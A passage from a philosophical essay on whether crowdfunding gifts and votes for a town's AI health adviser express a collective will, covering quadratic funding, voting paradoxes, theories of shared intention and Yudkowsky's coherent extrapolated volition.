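where each c is one person's gift. Ten gifts of $10 produce $1,000, of which the sponsor pays $900. A single gift of $100 produces $100, and the sponsor pays nothing. The formula favours broad support because free riding is worst where many people each benefit a little.

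The choice of square roots comes from Samuelson's condition:

1. When a giver adds one dollar, total funding rises by the sum of everyone's square roots divided by the square root of her own gift. With ten gifts of $10, that is about $10.
2. She keeps giving until her last dollar brings her exactly one dollar's worth of benefit.
3. At that point, her benefit from one more dollar of *funding* equals the square root of her gift divided by the sum of all the square roots.
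4. Added up over all the givers, these fractions make 1. So another dollar of funding brings the group one dollar of benefit, which is also what it costs.

It follows that a giver's desire for more funding is proportional to the square root of her gift. Someone who gives four times as much as her neighbour wants more funding twice as much. If this held in the town, a large giver who gave $820 would want it about 6.4 times as much as a small giver who gave $20, despite giving 41 times as much money.

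Buterin and colleagues' proof depends on demanding assumptions, including that people are selfish and act independently, and that society has already distributed resources fairly. In their basic version, a tax on every citizen pays for whatever the formula adds to the gifts, and they assume that givers ignore how their own gifts affect that tax. For the town's $100,000 in gifts, the formula would prescribe total funding of about $47 million. In practice, sponsors set a budget and scale the subsidies down. Pasquini found that in Gitcoin's main categories, the prescribed subsidies exceeded the available money less than four days into rounds that lasted more than two weeks. After that, projects competed for shares of a fixed pot.

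A formula that favors projects with many contributors gives people a reason to fake contributors. Buterin and colleagues imagine a sponsor who pays out a tenth of what the formula prescribes. Suppose a cheat gives $1 under each of 20 names. The formula prescribes $400, so his project gets $40, and if the project is his own bank account, he has doubled his money. Checking identities would stop him, but it wouldn't stop real people who collude. If 100 people give $1,000 each to a sham project, it receives $1 million, which they can split equally for a profit of $9,000 each.

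Such a cartel is unstable if its members are selfish. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801 as her share of the slightly smaller total and keeps her $1,000, so she is $801 better off than if she had paid. But friends who trust one another might all contribute. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that quadratic funding is meant to help communities direct themselves but relies on their members not having strong ties outside the system.

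That is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a collective volition in the town's gifts. Miller and colleagues prove that if even one person cares about another who benefits from a project, quadratic funding no longer gives the best result and provides too much. In their example, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits from another, but she has many friends who donate for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project takes the whole budget. The formula therefore becomes a less reliable measure of what each contributor would gain as contributors share more of one another's aims.

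Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that rewards a project for agreement between different social groups. Each pair of groups adds to the subsidy only if the project has donors from each group who don't belong to the other. Gitcoin knew little about its donors' friendships, so it treated everyone who had given to the same project as a group. Organisers used the new formula, or a blend of it with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. All eight managers interviewed thought it distributed money better, but one pointed out that it penalises people who reach the same opinion independently. Similar donations alone don't show whether the donors decided separately or together.

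### Weighing the town's votes by money

The alert rule passed with one vote per person, but it would have lost if votes had been weighted by dollars given or by the square root of each person's gift.

| How votes count | For the rule | Against the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | 600 | 400 | Passes |
| By dollars given | 12,000 | 88,000 | Fails |
| By the square root of dollars given | about 2,683 | about 4,205 | Fails |

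The small givers favoured the rule by 600 to 300, a lead that the 100 large givers can cancel if each of them counts for three small givers. The outcome therefore depends on whether giving 41 times as much money should count for more or less than three votes. The large givers would outweigh all 600 supporters even if votes were weighted by the square root of the money given, which may seem a fair compromise between counting people and counting dollars.

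Quadratic funding can't be used to settle that question, because its argument for square roots applies to money given for the thing being decided, and these people gave for an adviser. Someone who gave a lot because he cares about health advice might only mildly dislike alerts, but the weighted count would treat him as a strong opponent of the rule. Proposals to give donors a veto over what an AI project does have the same problem if the veto is justified by the size of their gifts.

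The town could instead sell votes on the rule itself. *One Man, One Bid* (2016) proposes a system in which people buy votes at a quadratic cost, so that ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. Each voter then gets back the average of what the others paid, which moves money from those who gain from the result to those who lose. A resident with strong feelings about alerts could express them by buying more votes. Under one vote per person, someone who is terrified that her husband will get a message has no more say than someone who barely read the ballot.

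Rich people can still express strong feelings with less sacrifice than poor people can. A $20 gift from someone who earns $20,000 a year and an $820 gift from someone who earns $820,000 are each a thousandth of the giver's income. The two gifts may be equal sacrifices, or the $20 may have been much harder to spare. Critics of large-scale philanthropy make a similar complaint on grounds of democratic equality.

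Dividing each gift by the giver's income wouldn't fully solve the problem. In the experiments that Suchon and Théroude pooled, richer players gave a smaller share of their money as inequality grew, while poorer players' share didn't change significantly. Researchers had usually assigned the starting sums at random, so the richer players weren't simply people who cared less about the fund. Suchon and Théroude suggest that players try to match the share others give, which costs a rich player more. A town could avoid using incomes by giving everyone an equal budget of voting credits to spread over several issues. The credits would show which issues matter most to each resident, but not whether Anna cares more about alerts than Ben does.

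Wealth can also influence a group that has no rule for weighting money. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave groups of four people a choice of projects to fund, each of which needed 132 tokens. In the main version, members had 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens, and each had a different favourite that paid them slightly more than the other projects. They couldn't talk to one another. Groups funded a project in 102 of 180 rounds, and in 98 of those it was the richest member's favourite. The other members expected everyone else to back her project, and they would have wasted their tokens on a project that nobody else backed. She knew nothing that they didn't, so they weren't deferring to her judgement. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that contributions reflected beliefs about what the group expected rather than individual preferences.

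The town's small givers may have done the same. If they knew that the large givers wanted a particular adviser, backing it was sensible even for those who would have preferred another. The money is good evidence that 1,000 people would pay part of the cost of an adviser, given the terms and neighbours they had. We can't use it to rank their wishes by strength, because they had different amounts to give, and it is almost no evidence of what they wanted on alerts. The ballots are much better evidence about alerts, although they are still 1,000 separate answers.

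## When many wishes become one group's will

Two contributors can tick the same box on the alert rule after asking themselves different questions. One asks whether alerts would suit her own family and the other asks whether they would be good for the town, but the count is the same either way.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau built much of *The Social Contract* (1762) on this difference. He distinguished the *will of all*, which is the sum of people's private interests, from the *general will*, which is what they want as citizens, for the common good. Rousseau thought that even a man who sells his vote still wants the common good. His fault is that when the assembly asks whether a law would benefit the state, he answers instead that it would benefit some person or party.

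### When a vote shows the general will

Rousseau believed that counting votes could reveal the general will if citizens had adequate information and each made up his own mind. Their differing private interests would then largely cancel out, leaving the interest they have in common. Factions prevent this because their members vote as a bloc. If one faction is big enough to win on its own, the result is only that faction's private will. Rousseau also required a law to apply to everyone who makes it, so that nobody gains by making it burdensome for others.

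The alert vote looks doubtful on both counts. All 100 large givers voted against the rule, and they may have decided together rather than separately. Some of the 600 supporters may not intend to use the adviser, in which case they voted for a rule that will apply only to other people.

Such checks can discredit a result, but they can't prove that voters had the common good in mind. Unanimity can't prove it either. Rousseau repeats Tacitus's story of the Roman senators who made a deafening noise while cursing Vitellius, a rival of the emperor Otho, so that if Vitellius ever became their master, he wouldn't know what each of them had said.

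Rousseau also noticed that people must form a group before they can vote as one. If a master enslaves scattered individuals one by one, he has an "aggregation" and not an "association", however many there are. More recent philosophers have tried to specify what makes a group an association.

### What it takes to intend something together

A common goal isn't enough to give a group one will. John Searle's example is people running to the same shelter in the rain. The town's 1,000 contributors look a lot like those people if they found the same funding page on separate evenings and don't know one another.

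For Searle, the difference lies in what each person intends. The people in the rain each think "I am running to the shelter". Dancers performing a piece in the park might make exactly the same movements, but each would think "*we* are performing this". Searle calls this a we-intention and holds that no combination of ordinary "I" intentions adds up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his main example, a class of business graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each sets out to get rich, believing that this is his part in helping humanity. They aren't cooperating, even if they all know that the others are doing the same.

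Some contributors may resemble the graduates ("I'm getting cheap advice, and it will help the town too"), while others think "we're building this". Searle doesn't say how many contributors of the "we" kind the town needs. On his account, someone can even have a we-intention alone, as when a man believes he is helping you push your stalled car but you are only stretching your calves against the bumper.

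Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of individual ones. On his account, a couple share an intention to cook dinner when three things are true:

1. Each intends that they cook dinner.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, through plans that mesh, meaning that the couple can carry them all out together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Two people can cook together for different reasons. But if one plans to add water to the pan and the other secretly swaps it for wine, their plans don't mesh.

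In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limits his account of shared intention to small groups in which nobody has authority over the rest, such as two people singing a duet. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) argues that the account can't cover large groups. People can intend only what they think they can settle, and a contributor with $20 can't settle whether 999 people she has never met will pay for an adviser. An assurance contract, which charges people only if enough of them sign up, would help somewhat. But she still wouldn't be adjusting her plans to theirs, so by Bratman's test the contributors have parallel wishes rather than a shared intention.

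Shapiro's own test is easier to pass. In his main example, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off a house and Charlie to apply the new paint. Neither painter cares whether the job gets finished, and if Charlie quit, Baker would not mind and would still collect his money. Yet they paint the house together, because Abel designed a plan for them to do so and each accepts it. Accepting it includes letting the other do his part. They also settle conflicts peacefully, and all this is common knowledge.

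The contributors could meet those conditions. The organisers designed the appeal so that many gifts would pay for one adviser, and even someone who gave to see her name on the donor list went along with that. But this gives little support to collective volition. Shapiro says that Baker and Charlie act together *without* sharing an intention. He also says that where a plan doesn't cover something, members share nothing further until they work out and accept the details, and the town's plan didn't cover alerts.

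### Joint commitment and group agents

Margaret Gilbert starts from what people who act together can demand of each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José suddenly turns back, Marta has the standing to rebuke him, which a bystander doesn't obviously have. Gilbert attributes this standing to their *joint commitment* to endorse the goal "as a body". People create a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, under conditions of common knowledge, and nobody can cancel it alone unless the parties have some special understanding.

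Gilbert holds that reaching the bank is still Marta and José's collective goal even if Marta is secretly planning to start a quarrel halfway and José is planning to complain about his knee. On this view, a collective will is much easier to find among 1,000 people, but it is a poor guide to what any of them privately wants.

Gilbert thinks the account works for people who don't know each other, and *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) extends it to very large populations. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, people can express readiness to be committed together without saying anything, through an action that the background lets others understand that way. The wording of the funding page therefore matters a great deal. A contributor who clicks "Join us and help decide how it works" has plausibly expressed this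 readiness, but one who clicks "Buy a year of advice" has not.

People can also commit in advance, within limits, to whatever a process decides. If the contributors joined on the understanding that members would vote on sensitive features, the alert rule could count as the group's own on Gilbert's account, even though 400 of them dislike it. This wouldn't settle whether they had a moral duty to go along with it, since Gilbert says that the "ought" of joint commitment isn't the moral one.

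Many philosophers find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. Gilbert allows for looser arrangements, such as two acquaintances who walk up Fifth Avenue together for as long as it suits them both. A funding page with a "cancel any time" button would create a similar arrangement. A more awkward objection is that expressing readiness to one another may already be a joint activity, in which case the account assumes what it is meant to explain.

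Christian List and Philip Pettit ask whether a group can be an agent in its own right. By their definition, which Dai quotes from *Group Agency* (2011), an agent has some representation of how things are and some motivation about how they should be, and it acts when the two don't match. Even a simple robot qualifies. A thousand payments don't, because they include no shared picture of the world and no way of acting on one. But if the contributors set up a committee that receives reports of false alarms, records what members decided and adjusts the detector accordingly, that organisation might well qualify.

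These accounts may be compatible. Butterfill (2025) argues that different cases of shared intention call for different theories. The handful of people who planned the appeal could pass Bratman's test, while the 1,000 who answered it could have at most a joint commitment. In either case, the contributors share a will about alerts only if they have joined a group and accepted a way of making decisions, since giving money alone doesn't create one.

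### When majorities contradict each other

A group agent has to be reasonably consistent, and majority voting can't guarantee that. Suppose a user asks the adviser how to come off a sleeping pill without seeing a doctor. Three committee members agree that the adviser should refuse a request only if the request is dangerous *and* refusing would prevent harm. They vote on each point:

| Member | This request is dangerous | Refusing would prevent harm | Refuse |
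|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B thinks the user will stop taking the pill anyway, with worse information. C thinks the risk is too small to call dangerous, but that a refusal would spare a few people some bad nights. Each member's views are consistent, but the committee's aren't, because a majority accepts each condition for refusing and a majority still rejects the refusal.

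Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the committee votes only on the conclusion, the adviser answers, but that decision contradicts the committee's own stated views. If it votes on the two conditions and lets the conclusion follow, the adviser refuses, although two of the three members think it should answer.

The problem comes from the study of courts. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, an appellant deserves a retrial if either the first trial used inadmissible evidence or somebody forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. So two of the three judges want a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it.

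An AI system makes the dilemma harder to avoid because it has to deal with requests that nobody has voted on. If developers trained the adviser on every majority in the table, its lessons would contradict each other. If they used only the last column, it would learn to answer the question about sleeping pills but would have no reasons to apply to one about heart medicine. That favours voting on the conditions, but doing so also gives members a reason to vote tactically. B wants the adviser to answer, and she can get that result just by saying that the request isn't dangerous. The committee would then officially hold that it is safe, although A and B both believe the opposite.

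### Does the group have a mind of its own?

Pettit uses such cases to argue that some groups have minds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, three colleagues are deciding whether to take the train from an airport. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on a different count, so none of them wants to take it. But on each count the other two think it passes, so if they decide by majority vote on each count, they will take the train. The group's judgement can't be a summary of the members' judgements, since all three are against taking it. Pettit concludes that a group that regularly decides this way, and so acts consistently over time, can have a mind of its own.

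Individualists have a good answer. The colleagues took the train because each of them wanted the group to be consistent and accepted a procedure for making it so. Those are ordinary individual intentions, and once we include them, we don't need a group mind to explain the choice. B's tactical vote also supports the individualists, since it is much easier to explain as B trying to get her way than as the committee changing its mind about sleeping pills.

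Everyday language doesn't commit anyone to believing in group minds either. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig suggests that "we painted the house" describes one event with several agents and doesn't refer to a further agent called "we". And even if a large group did have aims of its own, its members might not share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a graduate student whose physics funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student doesn't care about that and wants to raise a family and pay the mortgage.

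An individualist can add that talking about a group's will is risky as well as unnecessary. Saying "the town wants alerts" leaves out the 400 contributors who voted against them and the 9,000 residents who never voted. It also makes it harder to see who is answerable when an alert goes to the wrong person.

This is a strong case against group minds, but it doesn't rule out shared intentions. Bratman is an individualist, and he thinks shared intentions are real patterns of individual intentions. Individualists can't, however, accept a group will that adds authority of its own, beyond whatever the members intended, promised or voted for. The town's defender would then have to justify the alert rule by pointing to what actual people did.

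### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Even an individualist can say that most members prefer one option to another. With three or more options, though, there may be no majority favourite. Suppose three contributors rank the possible alert rules like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Alert a relative | Alert a nurse | No alerts |
| Ben | Alert a nurse | No alerts | Alert a relative |
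| Carla | No alerts | Alert a relative | Alert a nurse |

Ben trusts the nurse but would rather have no alerts than a call to his father. Carla values her privacy, but if somebody must know, she wants it to be family. Anna and Carla prefer a relative to a nurse, so the relative wins that vote 2–1. Anna and Ben prefer the nurse to no alerts, so the nurse wins that one, also 2–1. But Ben and Carla prefer no alerts to a relative, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

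If the chair holds one vote between two of the options and then another between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. The chair can therefore get any result she likes by choosing the order.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions that each seem modest. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, no one person's preferences can always decide the outcome.

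Voting on pairs of options satisfies the three conditions but fails to produce a consistent ranking, as Anna, Ben and Carla discovered. Points systems do produce one, but the order of two options can depend on whether a third is on the ballot. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters. Four rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins with four votes out of seven. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, b wins by 9 points to 8. If c is then removed and the two remaining options are scored in the same way, with one point for a first choice, a wins 4–3, although nobody has changed their mind about a or b.

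### Riker's conclusion and the replies

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from such results that if the same ballots produce different winners under different reasonable methods, there is no popular will independent of the method. Chairs also manipulate agendas and voters hide their real preferences, so the public usually can't tell whether the winner was a genuine favourite. Riker still valued elections, but mainly because they let people remove their rulers.

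One reply is that he inferred too much. Some sets of ballots have no clear winner, but that doesn't mean every set lacks one. If 950 of the 1,000 contributors ranked the same alert rule first among three, then counting first choices, awarding points and voting on pairs would all select it.

Cycles also require a particular kind of disagreement. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that they can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose the town is deciding whether the adviser should wait for one, three or five warning signs before it sends an alert. The middle voter's favourite will then beat every alternative. Anna, Ben and Carla ended up in a cycle because their options differ both in whether anybody is told and in who is told. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003),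 re-examined the historical cycles that Riker described and argued that the evidence for them was poor.

Others return to Rousseau. If voters are judging what would be good for the town, they can be right or wrong, and a voting method is a way to find the right answer. That answer can exist even when two voting methods disagree, just as there is still a temperature when two thermometers disagree. The Marquis de Condorcet, who also discovered voting cycles, worked out the mathematics in the 18th century. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups do better still, but they do worse if each person is usually wrong. This argument works for a question like whether alerts save lives. It is much less convincing for how much privacy a life saved is worth, because that question may have no correct answer.

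Riker's argument therefore only partly undermines the alert vote. With two options, there could be no cycle, and more contributors wanted the rule than wanted no rule. But whoever wrote the ballot chose those options, and if it had also offered alerts to a nurse, that option might have beaten both of the others.

### Summaries written by AI

A town could ask people to write down what they think, rather than choose from fixed options, and have a language model summarise the answers. Revel and Pénigaud argue that such summaries should guide a community but never bind it.

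Revel and Pénigaud hold that the collective will is *indeterminate*, meaning there is no fact about it apart from the procedures people use to find it. They share Riker's reasons and add that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. The same person may vote one way in secret and another way in public. Secrecy protects her from pressure, while a public vote makes her answer for her choice, so it is hard to say which vote shows her real preference. Some descriptions of what people want are still better than others, because they respond to real changes in opinion. Revel and Pénigaud would have communities treat these descriptions like a compass, which shows possible directions without prescribing a route.

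In the system Revel and Pénigaud propose, a model talks privately with each participant, supplying facts and opposing arguments, and then writes up where people agree and disagree. They deny that the result is the judgement of a collective agent. Members of a citizens' assembly, who may meet over several months, can become a group with a common purpose and take responsibility for what they recommend. People who type their answers separately haven't formed a group, however well the model describes their views.

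Their best argument against binding summaries is that nobody can check a summary the way anyone in the town can recount 600 ballots and 400 ballots. They also argue that language models can't be held accountable for their decisions as officials can, partly because models are inconsistent, and that people might defer blindly to a machine they considered wiser than themselves. Better models might be more consistent, but people would then be more tempted to defer to them.

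Guidance alone isn't enough, however. When a worrying message comes in, the adviser either alerts someone or doesn't, so some rule has to be final. A summary could help the members draft that rule before they vote.

### From ratings to a common decision

Dai's reason for including that vote is that when developers train a model on people's ratings of single responses, they turn each rater's preference into a rule for everyone, which the rater may not want. A resident might like the adviser to be blunt with her but think it shouldn't be blunt with people who are frightened. Dai also cites evidence that people judge differently when asked about facts than when asked whether to apply a rule based on those facts.

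Dai, drawing on Rousseau, argues that pooling such ratings isn't enough to make the outcome legitimate. People also have to *re-commit* to the common decision, each accepting it as their own after everyone's opinions have gone into it. In the town, members might rate sample responses, see the resulting rule in plain words, and then say whether they accept it for everybody, including themselves. Some who rated alerts highly might well balk at that point.

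It is less clear what happens if the 400 refuse. If the rule requires their acceptance, each of them has a veto. Dai suggests that people can disagree with an outcome and still have consented to the process, as the losers of an election usually have. But if that earlier consent is enough, it isn't obvious what re-commitment adds.

Part of the answer may be that the contributors have to renew their acceptance. Rousseau wrote that a people can say it wants what its ruler wants today, but can't promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. The contributors are in a similar position each time the developer replaces the model their adviser runs on.

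## Informed wishes in Yudkowsky's collective volition

A contributor can renew her acceptance of the alert rule every year and still be wrong about what the rule does. She may think that one alert in ten is a false alarm when the true figure is six in ten. According to the third premise, the will that counts is the one she would have if she knew the true figure. She hasn't expressed that will, so somebody has to work out what it is.

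Yudkowsky proposed doing this for all of humanity, and called the idea coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A superintelligent AI would "extrapolate" people's volition, meaning it would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer developing together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list in June 2004 that the AI should do what humanity would *decide* under those conditions, and shouldn't treat people's wants as targets to satisfy, because it could then meet the targets by changing people so that they wanted something easier.

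The town's health adviser is far less powerful than that, but anyone in the town who says "they'd have voted differently if they'd known" is also extrapolating the voters' wishes.

### How far to extrapolate

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. This is an easy case, because a friend who knows where the diamond is can open both boxes and let him look. Yudkowsky made the case harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asking what code he would want an AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Some of his present wishes still apply, though. He wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

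Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education and a lot of argument before you agreed. At a long distance, you couldn't make sense of the wish at all.

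If a contributor hears the real rate of false alarms and says "then I'm against it", her informed wish is a short distance from her current one. If she would change her mind only after a year of answering calls on a crisis line, the distance is medium. A contributor who wants her family to know if she is ever in danger, but would never forgive anyone who told them, is muddled, and more information may not help her.

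In Yudkowsky's example of a medium distance, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says this is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. That person would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replaced the murder in Yudkowsky's example with a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, and the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. A Fred who had outgrown this attraction would be disgusted by the marriage. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, marrying Susie isn't part of Fred's volition either, but few people would want a machine to stop the wedding. Goertzel wrote that he would be "extremely wary" of any being that treated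 him this way and told him it was what he really wanted.

The wedding is a fairer test than the murder. We want someone to stop the murder whatever Fred wants, because Steve has a right not to be killed, so we easily accept a doubtful account of Fred's wishes.

Yudkowsky had some of the same worries about people who extrapolate others' wishes. He thought a helpful person shouldn't normally go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting one another's considered wishes and too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". In his view, if a person, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI.

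The organisers of the town's adviser are in the same position as the politician. They can tell the 400 opponents about a trial in which alerts saved lives. If the 400 still object, the organisers can't count them as supporters by claiming that wiser versions of them would have voted yes.

### When informed wishes agree

CEV combines people's wishes according to their "coherence", Yudkowsky's term for strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, rather than by majority vote. Coherence rises as more people agree, as they feel more strongly, and as their reasons become more settled. It falls as people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less.

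Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

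In the town, this rule seems to favour the 400. Sending a message to a relative is a definite act, and 60% support against 40% opposition may be too little to justify it. But a supporter whose brother died after a night of messages that nobody read could say that silence needs approval instead. The effect of a rule that makes "no" easier depends on which outcome counts as doing nothing, and people who disagree about alerts may disagree about that too.

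Yudkowsky soon worried that the rule, by always requiring a lot of agreement for changes, might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. He says in the paper that he changed his mind within two days of writing it. He moved the rule from the starting design to a set of arrangements that people might later choose to live under.

If people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, the AI isn't supposed to force them to. It should leave options open, and if those wishes are too chaotic overall, it should shut down safely. "Humanity doesn't want anything" is a possible result. The Arbital entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of an AI that finds that nearly everyone wants to avoid death by paperclip machine, but that people have no common view on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the deaths without imposing a choice of toppings.

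Yudkowsky expected people's informed wishes to agree a fair amount, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes. He also thought that hatreds, such as those between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

In the LessWrong post *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it questioned the idea that people from very different times would reach similar conclusions. The idea seems to assume that human values have mostly progressed over the centuries, when they may have mostly drifted. In the discussion, one reader pointed out that religious people often know they would worship a different god if they had grown up elsewhere, and that this doesn't weaken their faith. Another asked why the AI would need to consult anybody in particular if Archimedes, a murderer and a chimpanzee would all end up with the same wishes.

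That last question matters for anyone who calls the result a *collective* will. If people agree only after the AI has changed them a great deal, most of the agreement may come from the changes. If the AI changes them less, the result is more plausibly their own will, but more of their disagreements will remain.

### Why not follow each person's own volition?

A simpler plan would be to have the AI give each person what they individually would want. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might eventually choose this. He argued against starting with it:

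1. The programmers may choose a bad starting arrangement, so people must be able to replace it.
2. Under a collective arrangement, people can decide together to give each person control over their own life.
3. Under an individual arrangement, nobody's volition has the authority to change the rules about who counts as an individual or how individuals may affect one another.
4. So an individual start would make the programmers' mistakes permanent, and a collective start wouldn't.

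Yudkowsky's example for the third step is a six-month-old baby. The idea that she will grow into an ordinary adult exists in her parents' minds and in her genes, but not in her own mind. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn her into some kind of super-infant. If most people later found this horrifying, they would have no way to change the rule.

The third step isn't true of groups in general. The town's contributors began as 1,000 individuals with their own money and formed a group by agreement. Going from individual to collective control is impossible only if the AI enforces its first rules forever and those rules give people no way to combine. A designer could write rules that let people combine. Yudkowsky might reply that the designer would then have to decide how many people must agree and whom they could bind, and that a mistake about this might also be permanent.

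The second step is weaker because a collective that can give individuals control over their own lives may not want to. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity formed one bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%. For the 20%, starting with collective volition could be just as irreversible as starting with individual volition.

Christian Rovner, whose questions appear in the paper, was uneasy about this for libertarian reasons. Yudkowsky asked whether he would want people to be bound by a small minority's idea of an inalienable right if they didn't share it. Rovner answered that it would bind only the minority themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this rule would build individual control into the design, so Rovner would be imposing libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the design for a similar reason. He expected humanity to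 add one, but thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

Yudkowsky's reply treats leaving people alone as another way of imposing on them. But on the ordinary view of consent, a user who hasn't agreed to alerts keeps her right to privacy no matter how many other people would agree on her behalf. Uncertainty about which rights people have is a better reason to write a short list and allow amendments than to write no list at all. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if libertarianism is correct, his design was wrong even after allowing for his own uncertainty.

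He also denied that CEV would have any moral authority. He said that if it did something he disagreed with, he wouldn't be under "the slightest obligation" to change his opinion. He saw it as a source of emergency help for humanity that reflected people's wishes "in an odd but useful way". So although CEV is the best-known account of an informed collective will, Yudkowsky didn't offer it as a reason for dissenters to obey.

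### Responsibility without extra votes

Yudkowsky assigned moral responsibility for the whole attempt to implement CEV to the Singularity Institute, which published his paper, and to its donors. But he held that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. Donors could buy permission to speculate about CEV's results on a mailing list, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a permanent pass. He hoped the charge would discourage such speculation, which he considered fun but useless.

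Yudkowsky argues for equal votes by supposing that members of al-Qaeda, whose values he hated, were building a superintelligent AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them to consult everyone's extrapolated wishes, not only their own. They would consider him just as wrong as he considered them and would give him the same advice, so he should follow it.

This is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't require strict equality. Someone who is unsure of her values may still be justified in thinking them better than a terrorist's. Yudkowsky let the programmers stop the project but not adjust the results to suit themselves ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

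In a 2010 online discussion of CEV, participants discussed a similar veto for the institute's donors as a group. Each donor's influence would have depended on the share of their income that they gave, or on some other measure of effort, so that a poor donor could count for as much as a rich one. The donors would have had a single chance to say no and no control over the details. One participant worried that donors could increase their influence by taking lower salaries and more perks.

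### The contributors' check

The Arbital entry develops this idea into a longer process, as an answer to what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of humanity, even when fully informed, would happily create artificial people and keep them as slaves. The artificial people don't exist yet, so they have no vote. The people building the AI are in the other 10%. They wanted to be fair to everyone, but handing control to the 90% would be deeply unfair to the slaves. The process has six steps:

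1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive. It removes any thoughts they would have about someone checking the result, so that they can't shape their wishes to get past the check.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, with more weight for those who contributed more. The contributors vote yes or no on the first result. They can't edit it, and the AI ignores any hope they have of getting something better by refusing. They are judging only whether the result is too horrible to allow.
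3. If they vote yes, the AI carries out the first result.
4. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
5. The contributors vote on the new result in the same way, and the AI carries it out if they approve.
6. If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely, and people decide what to do next.

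The filter in the fourth step is somewhat fitting, because someone who thinks it is fine for the powerful to ignore others can't easily object to being ignored himself. It is also a clear change from Yudkowsky's 2004 view that anyone who tampered with CEV to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it.

Suppose the town's night nurse also serves seasonal farm workers who live outside it. Most of the 10,000 residents, well informed and calm, would like the adviser to put these workers at the bottom of his list. The contributors could veto this use of their system. That seems right, whether or not they are a majority. They claim a right to stop anyone from using what they built for something they find appalling, much like an engineer's right to stop work.

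That right is less obvious for donors. An engineer can stop working, but a donor has already given the money away and can't withdraw it unless she attached conditions. The Arbital entry suggests basing the weighting on a mix of what people did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much more they could have done. If the town weighted people by dollars instead, the 100 large givers would have 82% of the weight and control the veto.

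The veto also gives the farm workers no power of their own, so the first result would pass if the contributors shared the town's view of the workers.

### Who belongs in the group?

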